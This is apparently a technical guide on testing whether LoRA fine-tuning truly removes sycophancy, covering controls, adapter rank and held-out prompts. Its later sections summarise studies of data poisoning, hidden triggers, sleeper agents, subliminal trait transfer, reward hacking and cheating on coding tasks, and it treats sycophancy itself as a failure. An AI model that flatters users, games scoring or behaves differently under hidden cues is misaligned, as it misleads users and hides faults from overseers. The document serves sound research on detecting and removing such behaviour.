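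Every adapter in the comparison should get the same number of passes over the data. Irpan and colleagues used one pass. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, most of the change on the false sums came within 500 steps, and on questions of opinion the models slowly became more sycophantic again after about 1,000 steps. Saving the adapter after each pass lets the developer see such a reversal. Picking the best pass by the sycophancy score alone is risky. In one reinforcement-learning run in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, the model began giving identical answers with and without the user's opinion for reasons unrelated to honesty, and its measured sycophancy fell to zero. Accuracy on questions without an opinion, and on prompts where the user is right, can reveal this failure.

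### Two controls

Developers can interpret a test result more easily if they compare it with results from models whose condition they already know. Two extra kinds of training run can produce these models.

In the *memorisation control*, the developer rewrites the replies for a random half of the training prompts and keeps the sycophantic replies for the rest. No rule separates the halves, so an adapter can fit both only by storing which prompts belong to each. The developer should assign whole groups of prompts to each half, and balance the halves by subject so that subject can't act as a rule. The developer can then test on wordings left out of training to measure how far a stored correction spreads to close copies of its prompt.

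Half of this control's training replies correct the user, so the model may also start correcting users about half the time on new prompts. Stored exceptions would instead produce a gap between how often the model corrects the user on rewritten and unrewritten training prompts. If the adapter can't produce that gap, it has not memorised which prompts were rewritten, and the developer can't use it as an example of stored exceptions.

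The *removal reference* starts with a model that lacks the behaviour. The developer installs the behaviour by fine-tuning, then trains an adapter on rewritten examples to remove it. The untouched original shows how a model without the behaviour performs on every test, including how quickly it learns the behaviour. For example, *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned models on subsets of an existing sycophancy dataset, using GPT-5-mini to write full replies because the dataset gave only the answers. The training also made the models behave differently when a prompt looked like a test, so installing sycophancy can change other behaviours too.

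An original model with little sycophancy may be hard to find. Even Qwen3-4B, one of the less sycophantic small models in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, started at 10% sycophancy. The developer could instead install an artificial habit, such as ending every answer with a proverb, which the original model is unlikely to have already, but would learn less about sycophancy. If a rank-8 adapter installs the behaviour by adding BA to a weight matrix, another rank-8 adapter can remove it exactly by adding −BA. Installing the behaviour with full fine-tuning makes such an exact reversal less likely. A recently installed behaviour may still be easier to remove than one from the model's original training, so success on the reference model does not guarantee success on the developer's model.

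### A worked example

Suppose 2,000 prompts pass the checks, in 400 groups that each contain five wordings of one source question. The developer assigns 280 groups to training, 40 to validation (for choosing among saved adapters) and 80 to testing. Half of the test groups come from subjects absent from training. In each training group, four wordings go into the training set and one is held out. This gives 1,120 training prompts, 280 unseen rewordings of training questions, 200 validation prompts and 400 test prompts. Every run also includes the same 280 extra prompts, one per training group, in which the user is right.

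The developer trains each version three times with different random seeds, because a single run could be unusual. The memorisation control has two versions, and the second swaps the halves so that every training group is rewritten in one and left unchanged in the other.

| Run | Starting model | Rewritten replies | Replies still showing the behaviour | Adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Developer's model | 1,120 | 0 | 3 |
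| Memorisation control | Developer's model | 560 | 560 | 3 |
| Memorisation control, halves swapped | Developer's model | 560 | 560 | 3 |
| Removal reference | Model with the behaviour installed | 1,120 | 0 | 3 |

That makes 12 adapters at one rank, plus one full fine-tuning run to install the behaviour. The developer should install it with other prompts, and then has to check that it appears on these 1,120 prompts. If it appears on only 1,000, the reference runs should use those 1,000, and a main run of the same size would make the comparison fairer.

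The 400 test prompts are five wordings each of 80 source questions, so their results are not independent. If the model treated all five wordings of a question alike, the 400 prompts would provide no more information than 80. A measured sycophancy rate of 10% would then have a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for 400 independent prompts. The developer should therefore calculate the uncertainty by resampling source questions, keeping the five wordings of each together, and write more source questions if the estimate is too imprecise.

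## How much an adapter can store, and what varying its rank shows

The twelve adapters in that plan share one rank, which the developer still has to choose. A very low rank could force each adapter to learn the general correction, but only if it left too little capacity to store a thousand separate corrections.

### Storage in bits

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured this room by training adapters on strings of 64 random tokens, each drawn from a list of 2,048. No token in such a string helps to predict another. A model that has never seen the string therefore needs log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits for each token, or 704 bits for the whole string. A model that gives string x the probability p(x) needs −log₂ p(x) bits. If that is less than 704, training must have stored the difference:

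stored bits = max(0, 704 + log₂ p(x))

They added this up over all the training strings for each of several training set sizes, then divided the largest total by the number of trainable weights. As a check, they scored strings the adapters had not seen and found less than 0.25 stored bits in each.

On a model with 2.2 million weights, full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per weight, a rank-16 adapter stored 3.40 and a rank-1 adapter stored 2.39. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with a standard design, a rank-1 adapter with 1.15 million weights stored 2.00 bits per weight. That figure was still rising when training stopped, so it is a lower bound.

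The number of weights alone predicts storage poorly, and two adapters of the same rank can have quite different capacities. Three adapters on the small model had about 37,000 weights each. The adapter on the feed-forward (MLP) layers, which process each token position separately, stored 3.06 bits per weight. The adapter on the attention layers, which bring in information from earlier positions, stored 2.03, and an adapter spread over both kinds stored 2.99. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the feed-forward adapter stored more than four times as much per weight as the attention adapter (2.27 bits against 0.53). Tan, Du and Feng suggest that a feed-forward adapter directly changes the vector from which the model makes its prediction, while an attention adapter has to work through averages over earlier positions. Storage also depends on the frozen model. A rank-16 adapter on a randomly initialised model stored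 only 0.71 bits per weight, but 3.23 with the addition of a single trainable number that scaled the model's outputs.

The rank-8 adapter that Gröger and colleagues describe has 9.2 million weights, so at 2 bits each it can hold 18.4 million bits. If the developer's thousand rewritten replies average 150 tokens, and fixing their exact wording takes 2 bits per token, they would need roughly 300,000 bits, or 1.6% of the adapter's capacity. A rank-1 adapter with 1.2 million weights can hold 2.4 million bits, so the same replies would take up 12.5% of it.

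The figure of 2 bits per weight is close to what Tan, Du and Feng measured at rank 1 on a model of the same size, and is probably a conservative estimate for rank 8. The 2 bits per token is an assumption, which the developer can replace with the untrained model's average loss per token on the rewritten replies, divided by 0.693 to convert to bits. The answer hardly depends on this figure, because the rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-1.5B stored 94% of the information in 3,200 random strings, or about 205,000 tokens at 11 bits each. The developer's replies contain 150,000 tokens, so most of their content would fit even if they were random strings of the same kind.

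Storing exceptions may take far less space than storing wording. In the memorisation control described above, the model can already answer every question correctly. The adapter only has to record which of the 280 groups to correct, which in principle takes about one bit per group, or 280 bits. Even a rank-1 adapter has room for millions of bits, so lowering the rank can't make an adapter too small to store the exceptions.

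### What training actually stores

The adapter on Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on those 3,200 strings about 320 times. To measure what ordinary fine-tuning stores, Tan, Du and Feng trained a rank-4 adapter for three passes on 2,000 three-digit additions, a task on which the model was already 77% accurate. They compared how much training shortened the encoding of these answers and of 2,000 unseen ones. The encoding of the trained answers shrank by 215 bits more in total. Adapters trained on other sums showed a gap of 22 bits between the same two sets, so about 193 bits were specific to the training examples, or roughly a tenth of a bit per example.

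They also planted secrets in another training set, such as an invented user's code that the prompt didn't reveal. A random two-digit code carries 6.6 bits. The adapter stored 5.4 of them when the code appeared four times in the data, and almost all when it appeared more often. An eight-digit number carries 26.4 bits, of which the adapter stored 4.5 after one appearance and 23.8 after sixteen. Reinforcement learning on the same data stored none of the secrets, because it rewards only answers the model produces, and the model hardly ever guessed a code correctly.

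The adapter stored very little about answers that followed from a rule but a great deal about arbitrary answers, in line with Feldman's argument. The random halves of the memorisation control are more like the secrets.

Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, tested statements that contradict what a model has learned, such as that Paris is in Italy, which are closer to exceptions. They trained adapters of rank 2 to 1,024 on two 8-billion-parameter models, using between 1,000 and 20,000 tokens of such statements or of invented phone numbers. Adapters of higher rank stored more. At a fixed rank, performance fell as the number of facts grew, and it fell sooner at low ranks. Even at 11 bits per token, 20,000 tokens come to only 220,000 bits, so performance probably fell well before these adapters were full. The capacity calculation is best treated as an upper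 limit that ordinary training may not come close to.

Back and colleagues found that adapters stored the most per weight at low ranks, whereas Tan, Du and Feng found that storage per weight rose with rank. The results may differ because Back and colleagues measured the largest set of facts that an adapter could reproduce to a fixed standard, while Tan, Du and Feng counted every stored bit, including those of half-learned strings.

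### Rank and memorised examples

Higher ranks also made models reproduce more of their training text in an experiment with real medical records. Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on medical questions mixed with patient records, and included 30% of the records ten times. They then gave the model the beginning of a record and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. For the repeated records, it did so 0% of the time at rank 4, 0.3% at rank 16, 21% at rank 64, 49% at rank 256 and 50% at rank 1,024. For records that appeared once, the rate stayed below 1% at every rank. Accuracy on medical questions varied only between 51% and 54%.

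Bossy and colleagues lowered the learning rate as they raised the rank, so each figure reflects both settings, not rank alone. They also compared adapters with full fine-tuning on several models, and the adapters consistently memorised less, in some cases by a factor of ten. In one model they tracked both methods through training and found that the adapter had memorised less at similar accuracy, so stopping full fine-tuning earlier would probably not have closed the gap.

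Full fine-tuning may also be better than LoRA at fitting examples that go against the main pattern. In *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Steele (2026) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each example Steele tracked, and they disagreed widely on the "contested" ones. In four small models, the loss on contested examples rose during LoRA training and fell during full fine-tuning. Steele's explanation is that a low-rank update can't fit both the clear and the contested examples, so the fit to the contested ones gets worse.

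Two of Steele's results make that explanation doubtful. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the loss on contested examples rose more at rank 16 (by 0.131) than at rank 4 (by 0.098), although rank 16 restricts the adapter less. In RoBERTa, one of the small models, rank-4 adapters reached an average accuracy of 56%, against 68% for full fine-tuning. Steele used the same low learning rate for every method, so the adapters may have been at an earlier stage of training, when a network has fitted the common pattern but not yet the exceptions, as Chatterjee found with mislabelled digits.

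### Rank and general behaviour

Rank might also affect which solution training finds. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (Cundy, 2025) proposes that an adapter with little capacity can't learn a narrow new skill such as writing insecure code. Training would instead strengthen a general tendency the model already has, in this case towards malicious behaviour. At very low ranks the adapter couldn't learn anything, and at very high ranks it would learn the narrow skill, so broad misalignment should peak in between. If the same held for corrections, an adapter of middling rank would be more likely to learn a general habit of correcting than a list of exceptions.

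Cundy fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds each. Loss on held-out insecure code fell steadily as rank rose, while broad misalignment peaked near rank 50 and then declined. The theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence is weak. Only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and most of those came from two questions. Misalignment was still statistically significant at high ranks. Above rank 192, Cundy also had to compress the model's weights to 4 bits each to fit them into memory.

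The scoring may have produced some of the decline. It counted an answer as misaligned only if it was also coherent. The high-rank models, which had lower loss, more often replied with snippets of code, which generally scored as incoherent, so the scoring would have excluded more of their answers.

A similar but much more pronounced curve appears in subliminal learning, in which one model passes a hidden preference to another through unrelated data. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They trained a "student" on 10,000 of these sequences, which contained only numbers, and then asked it questions such as which animal it liked best. When the animal was the wolf, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from about 1% at rank 2 to 50% at rank 32, then fell to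 10% at rank 512, compared with 9% before training. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning.

The best rank depended on the animal (8 for cats, 64 for eagles) and on the system prompt. The usual prompt calls the student Qwen, its real name. When Nief and colleagues trained and tested it under a prompt that called it ChatGPT, the wolf effect peaked at rank 8 instead of 32 and reached 98%. The same rank-8 student mentioned wolves only 0.9% of the time under the Qwen prompt. A sweep that tests each adapter only under its training prompt would not show this drop.

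The table sets these results beside the medical records at the ranks that both experiments covered.

| Rank | Repeated medical records continued exactly (Bossy and colleagues) | Answers mentioning wolves, Qwen prompt (Nief and colleagues) | Answers mentioning wolves, ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 9% | 96% |
| 16 | 0.3% | 22% | 98% |
| 64 | 21% | 46% | 86% |
| 128 | 37% | 37% | 36% |
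| 256 | 49% | 22% | 18% |

The models and tasks differ, so only the trends in the columns are comparable. Recitation increases with rank, while the hidden trait fades at high ranks. Nief and colleagues suggest that the student could match the numbers either by memorising their distribution or by adopting the teacher's preference, which is entangled with them. They don't know why training leads to one solution in some runs and the other in others.

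A behaviour that the training data shows openly may need very little rank. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained three reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests. Rank-1 adapters preserved far more of the models' reasoning ability than full fine-tuning did, and made them about as safe on a separate set of 310 requests. Among the ranks tried on the largest model, rank 1 gave the best balance of safety and reasoning on one reasoning test and close to the best on another. Full fine-tuning spread its changes over many more directions than a rank-1 adapter does.

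Xue and Mirzasoleiman connect the result to earlier evidence that refusal depends on one or a few directions in a model's activations, since a rank-1 adapter supplies one direction at each matrix. The model also refused requests from another collection, so stored exceptions are unlikely to explain the refusals. However, the paper did not test jailbreaks, so the result doesn't distinguish removal from either kind of suppression. Correcting a user may also need more than refusing does, because the model's response has to depend on whether the user's claim is true.

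### Nominal and effective rank

The rank that a developer sets is only an upper limit on the number of directions an adapter uses. Any matrix BA breaks down into independent directions, each with a strength known as its singular value. An adapter of rank 8 has eight of them, but one may be so strong that the other seven barely matter. In *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, Sawada and Goyal (2026) measure this with the effective rank:

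effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of them all. Eight equal strengths give an effective rank of 8. If one direction has 93% of the total and the other seven have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.5.

In adapters on one type of feed-forward matrix in Qwen2.5-0.5B, Sawada and Goyal found an effective rank of 145 at rank 256, 265 at rank 512 and 361 at rank 896, so the share of the available rank in use fell from 57% to 40%. The hidden preference that Nief and colleagues studied was even more concentrated. At ranks below 64, the strongest single direction in each matrix was enough to reproduce most of it. A sweep from rank 8 to rank 32 may therefore quadruple the adapter's size without much changing the part that produces the behaviour.

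Effective rank can matter even when nominal rank stays the same. Sawada and Goyal added a term to the loss that rewards spreading the update evenly over directions. At rank 512, the model fit the training data almost as before but forgot less of ordinary text. Effective rank measures how evenly an update is spread, not how many bits it stores, so this result doesn't show that the adapters trained without the term lacked capacity.

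### Whether rank matters

A contrary view is that rank is one training setting among many and does not change how a model generalises at a high level. Cheng and Lippl's results fit this view, since rank had no consistent effect on how their models learned a rule together with an exception. The success of rank 1 in safety training fits it too. Tan, Du and Feng also cite work by Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab in which LoRA matched full fine-tuning whenever the adapter had enough capacity, and an adapter has enough for a thousand rewrites. On this view, most rank sweeps show how far each adapter got in training, which depends on the learning rate and batch size as much as on rank.

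The objection is strong against Steele's comparison and Cundy's sweep, but weaker against the hidden-trait results. Too little training could explain why the trait is weak at low ranks, but not easily why it fades again at high ranks, where adapters usually fit their data faster. However, the best rank changed when Nief and colleagues changed one name in the system prompt, so it is hard to recommend any particular rank. They also found that the batch size and the randomness of the teacher's sampling changed the effect.

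Rank seems to affect both how much text a model can recite and the weak side effects of training, but there is little evidence that it determines whether an openly taught correction generalises. The developer can choose a moderate rank for convenience, but shouldn't count on it to keep the model from storing exceptions.

### A sweep that isolates rank

A sweep is still useful for the developer's own model, provided that only rank varies. Ranks of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 cover a wide range, and full fine-tuning can be the upper extreme if memory allows. Every adapter should go on the same matrices, because placement greatly affects capacity. Most LoRA software also multiplies BA by a scaling factor, usually written α/r, which the developer should keep constant.

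The developer needs to tune the learning rate separately at each rank, because its effect could easily be mistaken for an effect of rank. In trial runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tan, Du and Feng found that the same kind of adapter stored 57%, 76% or 86% of the available bits at three different learning rates. The developer should choose the rate by the loss on the validation prompts, since using the sycophancy score would favour the result the developer hopes for.

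Comparing adapters after the same number of passes is fair when they have the same rank, but when ranks differ, the smaller adapters can be less trained at that point. If the developer saves each adapter frequently during training, they can compare all of them at the same training loss, for example at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05 per token. If two ranks behave differently at equal passes but alike at equal loss, the difference was probably in how fast they trained.

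Each rank also needs several seeds. Nief and colleagues found that the seed used to generate the training data mattered much more than the training seed, so it is worth drawing a new sample of source questions for some runs as well as reshuffling the old one. Rare behaviours need far more test questions. It takes about 1,200 independent questions per rank just to make the difference between rates of 2% and 1% twice its standard error. The developer's 80 test groups are too few to detect that difference, though they are enough to detect a fall in sycophancy from 90% to 10%.

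The most informative plot shows sycophancy against adapter rank, with one line for the trained prompts and one for the new prompts.

| Trained prompts | New prompts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy falls as rank rises | Stays high | Higher ranks store more exceptions |
| Falls as rank rises | Falls with it | Low ranks learned too little, and what the others learned is general |
| Low at every rank | Low at every rank | A general change, which could be removal or either kind of suppression |
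| Low at every rank | Low at first, then rises with rank | Higher ranks store what lower ranks generalise |

Running the memorisation control at every rank makes the plot easier to interpret. This requires 45 adapters, with three main adapters and six controls at each of five ranks, not counting the trial runs. The controls replace the calculation in bits with a direct measurement of whether an adapter of that rank can keep exceptions apart under this training. Suppose that at rank 1 the control adapters correct the user on 52% of the rewritten training prompts and 49% of the unrewritten ones, while at rank 16 the figures are 95% and 6%. An adapter can then clearly store exceptions at rank 16, but apparently not at rank 1. If the main adapter at rank 1 nevertheless corrects the user on 93% of its training prompts, it has probably learned something more general than a list. The inference isn't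 certain, because the control has the harder task. Half of its examples pull against the correction, while none of the main adapter's do.

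## Testing on prompts the model was not trained on

The rank sweep compares trained prompts with new ones, but a prompt can be new in several ways. Good behaviour on a reworded question about Sydney is weak evidence of good behaviour in a ten-turn conversation about a medical claim. The developer can therefore test on prompts progressively further from the training data and note where the agreement returns.

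| Test prompt | Example | Stored exceptions | Removal or suppression | Conditional suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prompt | The original Sydney prompt | Corrects | Corrects | Corrects |
| Paraphrase | The Sydney claim in other words | Corrects if the wording is close | Corrects | Corrects |
| New question, same format | The user thinks Toronto is Canada's capital | Agrees | Corrects | Corrects |
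| New topic | The user thinks antibiotics cure flu | Agrees | Corrects | Corrects |
| New format or longer conversation | The user repeats the flu claim over several turns, or puts it in an essay to be proofread | Agrees | Corrects | Corrects, unless the format is itself a cue |
| Cue from the data that taught the behaviour | The flu claim, worded like the earlier training data | Agrees | Corrects | Agrees |

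Removal and suppression share a column because both predict the same answers on every test, so tests of this kind can't distinguish them. The same tests must also be run on the model before fine-tuning, because if it rarely agreed with the user on a prompt, its agreement there can't fall much.

If the model starts agreeing again in a new format, the correction may not generalise to that format, or the format may be a cue that brings the old behaviour back. The developer can test for a cue by putting questions the model now handles well into the new format. If the format is a cue, the model should agree again even on those questions.

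### Building the steps

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, built a sequence like this to test a method other than fine-tuning. In each of two small models, they used statements such as "I believe the answer is B" to identify 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy, then set those weights to zero. They then tested the models on close paraphrases, more natural wordings (a user checking homework, for example), questions from a separate dataset, and other kinds of pressure, such as a user who hopes the answer is B.

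The share of answers in which Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models, gave in to the user fell from 57.4% to 37.5% on new questions with the original wording, and from 57.6% to 40.3% on close paraphrases. It also fell on the more distant tests. After every method tested, the models gave in most often when the user supported the claim with an argument, so a test set containing only claims without arguments would miss the hardest case.

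Test conversations need several turns. *FIGS* (2026) ran eight models through 390 scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy, and their failure rates ranged from 26.2% to 64.4%. Of the failures it cites, 94% came after the model's first reply, so a single-reply test would have missed nearly all of them.

Each step also needs prompts on which the user, or a source the user quotes, is right. Shapira and colleagues found that, of two recent models, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When a more credible source made the suggestion, the figures were 27% and 98%, and the suggestion was correct on half of the questions, which the model had initially got wrong. Opus 5 was less sycophantic but also more stubborn. Zeroing the 1,000 weights similarly made the models less willing to accept correct answers from reliable sources.

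The developer also has to decide which kinds of agreement to test. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that agreeing with false facts shares a mechanism with overpraising a user's work or excessively validating their moral views. A developer who wants to stop those two behaviours as well needs separate test prompts for each.

### The held-out ratio

To compare adapters, it helps to have a single number for how far the correction carries over from trained to new prompts. For any set of prompts, let

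proportional fall = (rate before − rate after) / rate before

where the rate is how often the model agrees with a mistaken user. Then

held-out ratio = proportional fall on held-out prompts / proportional fall on trained prompts

Suppose an adapter cuts agreement on the trained prompts from 60% to 2%, a proportional fall of 0.967. If agreement on held-out prompts goes from 60% to 45%, the proportional fall is 0.25 and the ratio of the held-out fall to the trained fall is 0.26, so the effect on held-out prompts is about a quarter as large. If it goes from 60% to 4%, the fall is 0.933 and the ratio is 0.97.

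A ratio of 0.97 is evidence against stored exceptions but doesn't distinguish between the other three results. A ratio of 0.26 is harder to interpret because the model may have become slightly more willing to correct users on every subject, or may have stopped agreeing altogether on a quarter of the subjects and not changed on the rest. The developer should therefore calculate the ratio separately for each step and each subject, and report the rates beside it.

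The table gives approximate 95% confidence intervals for both examples, assuming the 280 trained source questions planned above, with one reply to each question before training and one after.

| Held-out source questions | Interval around 0.26 | Interval around 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.02 to 0.49 | 0.89 to 1.05 |
| 200 | 0.11 to 0.41 | 0.91 to 1.02 |
| 400 | 0.15 to 0.36 | 0.92 to 1.01 |

The planned 80 test questions are enough to tell the two adapters apart, but they leave the lower ratio very uncertain: it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.49. At 0.02, the adapter would have changed almost nothing beyond its training prompts, while at 0.49 it would have achieved about half the effect on other prompts.

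These intervals treat the rates before and after training as independent, but the developer tests the same questions both times. Resampling the source questions as described earlier, while keeping both measurements of each question together, usually gives a narrower interval. The new interval is the middle 95% of the ratios from 10,000 resamples. It still describes a single adapter, so the developer should report the ratio for each seed.

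The ratio becomes unstable when the adapter barely changes the model's behaviour on the trained prompts, because the denominator is then close to zero. It can also mislead if the model would sometimes have given the user's wrong answer anyway. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, corrected for this by subtracting the rate at which the original model chose that answer when the user had not suggested it. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to ignore a user's suggested answer, using its own replies to neutral versions of the questions. They then tested it on new question sets, with the same kind of suggestion and with eight other influences left out of training.

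As a control, they trained the model on neutral questions with its own neutral replies. The table shows the results for the trained influence and four of the others. For "Are you sure?" and answer order, the figures show how often the model changed its answer.

| Influence in the prompt | Before | After control training | After training against suggestions | Fall relative to the trained influence |
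|---|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests a wrong answer (trained) | 23% | 16% | 3% | 1 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% | 0.77 |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% | 0.83 |
| Faulty argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% | 0.13 |
| Order of the two options | 51% | 48% | 49% | 0.06 |
| Average of all eight untrained influences | 43% | 38% | 27% | 0.43 |

The last column compares one kind of new prompt with another, because even the suggested-answer test used new questions. Transfer was strong for some influences and almost absent for others, and Chua and colleagues found no obvious pattern. The control, further training on neutral replies, also reduced several of the effects, and measuring from its rates instead of the original model's lowers the average from 0.43 to 0.36.

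The average fall across the untrained influences was 37% when the training prompts used 64 paraphrases of the user's suggestion, but 20% when they used only one version. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but Irpan and colleagues used the same data on newer ones, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained on three sets of questions and tested on a fourth, where sycophancy fell without loss of accuracy on the plain questions.

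### Cues that bring the behaviour back

The full results of the poisoned-recipe experiment by Dubiński and colleagues show that a high ratio on ordinary prompts can easily hide conditional suppression. They ran it on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Poisonous fish recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data, and harmless recipes without fish made up the rest. The researchers tested with pairs of questions that differed only in a reference to fish or the sea, and sampled 100 answers to each.

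None of the mixtures produced misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 1.4% of the time when asked to choose historical guests for a seafood dinner. Both rates were lower than the rate for the fishing trip. Larger shares of poisonous recipes made the misalignment worse. On TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness, the model with 20% poisonous recipes did as well as the original model.

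The effect was much larger when the harmful data had a distinctive format. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and asked the models eight general questions, such as what they would wish for. In standard tests, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time after training on every mixture with up to 90% insecure code. They then added a system prompt telling the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. With 20% insecure code in the training data, the rate rose to 22.3%. For GPT-4.1, the rate was below 2.1% in standard tests and 31.2% with the added system prompt.

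With the coding prompt, the average rate rose with the share of insecure code, reaching 25.0% for GPT-4o at a 90% share, but on some questions it peaked at a lower share and then fell. To check this, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three mixtures, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap. An average over questions can therefore obscure where the behaviour remains.

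Much less misbehaviour remained when the model was trained on the helpful conversations after the insecure code instead of on a mix of the two. After 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt, compared with 0% for a model that had never trained on insecure code. That is about ten of 2,400 answers, from eight questions asked 100 times for each of three seeds.

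Dubiński and colleagues knew what the harmful data looked like and could choose their cues accordingly, but some of the cues that worked were still surprising. They trained GPT-4.1 on data that taught it a hidden Hitler persona, using a system prompt that told it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without that prompt, the persona almost never appeared. It returned when they used the prompt again. In some models, it also returned when they said never to adopt unexpected characters.

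The developer with the thousand rewrites has less information about which cues to try, because the sycophancy probably came from preference data that nobody can fully inspect. Searching the available earlier data for recurring formats, user descriptions and phrases will produce some candidates. The removal reference allows a cleaner check, since the developer chose the data that installed the behaviour and knows which cues to try.

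Each cue needs enough answers to detect the behaviour. If the true rate is 22.3%, twelve independent answers give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the rate is 0.41%, the same chance requires about 730 answers.

Misbehaviour can also survive in a whole type of task. Dubiński and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models in a realistic reinforcement-learning setup. The models learned to exploit flaws in how tasks were scored and became more broadly misaligned. Safety training on chat-like prompts then eliminated the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic evaluations, where the model carries out a task instead of just answering. MacDiarmid and colleagues called this context-dependent misalignment. This is a reason for the developer to test the model on tasks such as editing a report that contains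 the user's mistake, as well as on direct questions.

In an earlier experiment, from 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved maliciously only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Under some conditions this behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke it. Because the researchers planted the triggers on purpose, the experiment is a poor guide to how often conditional behaviour arises by accident, but it showed that standard safety training can leave such behaviour in place. The fish recipes and the insecure code show that a model can also learn a trigger from ordinary regularities in its data, without anyone intending it.

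### Evidence that good behaviour spreads

The strongest evidence for wide transfer comes from OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote difficult conversations in twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering, and rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. These conversations made up 5% of the model's reinforcement-learning data. A baseline model got the same amount of training on standard data only.

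The trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, which included tests of deception, sycophancy and cheating on coding tasks. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and it did significantly worse on three evaluations. In a stricter test, the 5% consisted only of health conversations, and the resulting model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On one set of impossible coding tasks, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. A model trained without any health or science conversations also improved on health evaluations.

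Jagadeesh and colleagues tested several other explanations for the improvement. When they kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits, none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, whereas rewarding the traits had improved seven. The trained model refused more often, at 23.9% against 13.2% on the alignment tests and 2.7% against 1.5% in everyday chat, but it did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when only prompts that both models answered were counted. It also improved on 14 of 16 evaluations based on real user traffic, although the average gain was smaller, at 3.6 percentage points compared with 9.1 across all 53 evaluations.

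They also used system prompts that openly asked for bad medical advice. These prompts lowered the baseline's average score on health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trained model's from 0.455 to about 0.336. Training had made the bad behaviour harder to bring out, but the prompts could still produce some of it.

### Why the results differ

The OpenAI result and the conditional-misalignment results could both be true of the same model. Jagadeesh and colleagues measured average behaviour across many tests and found that it improved. Dubiński and colleagues looked for particular prompts that still produced bad behaviour and found some. The health-only model, for instance, cheated much less on the coding tasks but was still a long way from a perfect score. Jagadeesh and colleagues didn't search for cues from earlier training data, so their results can't show whether any still triggered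 bad behaviour.

The models also differed at the start. In the conditional cases, researchers had trained the model to misbehave in a particular setting, and the good examples mostly came from other settings. None of the harmless recipes contained fish, so the model could fit all the data perfectly by treating fish as a signal to misbehave. Similarly, the chat-like safety training did not directly correct the models on agentic tasks. Researchers had not deliberately taught the OpenAI baseline to link a setting with bad behaviour.

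In the health-only experiment, good behaviour learned in one domain spread to others, so training data does not always have to cover every setting. The reward may be part of the reason, because training on the same conversations with a different reward had so little effect. Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised fine-tuning in that the model learns from its own attempts, but nobody has yet compared the two methods on the same behaviour with the same cues.

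The developer's data is better in one respect than the data in the conditional cases, because the rewrites correct the model on the very prompts where it misbehaved, so any cue in those prompts now appears with a correction. The risk comes from cues that the thousand prompts don't contain. The results of Chua and colleagues suggest that broad transfer is plausible for sycophancy, but it was uneven even in their results, and the developer shouldn't assume it for an untested format.

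### Lower loss can go with worse behaviour

Calculating the loss on held-out rewrites is cheaper than generating and judging thousands of replies, but it can favour the wrong model. In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 1,912 conversations that followed a travel-booking procedure with 14 stages and several decision points. The worse model, which used a rank-32 adapter, had the lower loss on held-out conversations, at 0.81 per token compared with 0.89 for full fine-tuning.

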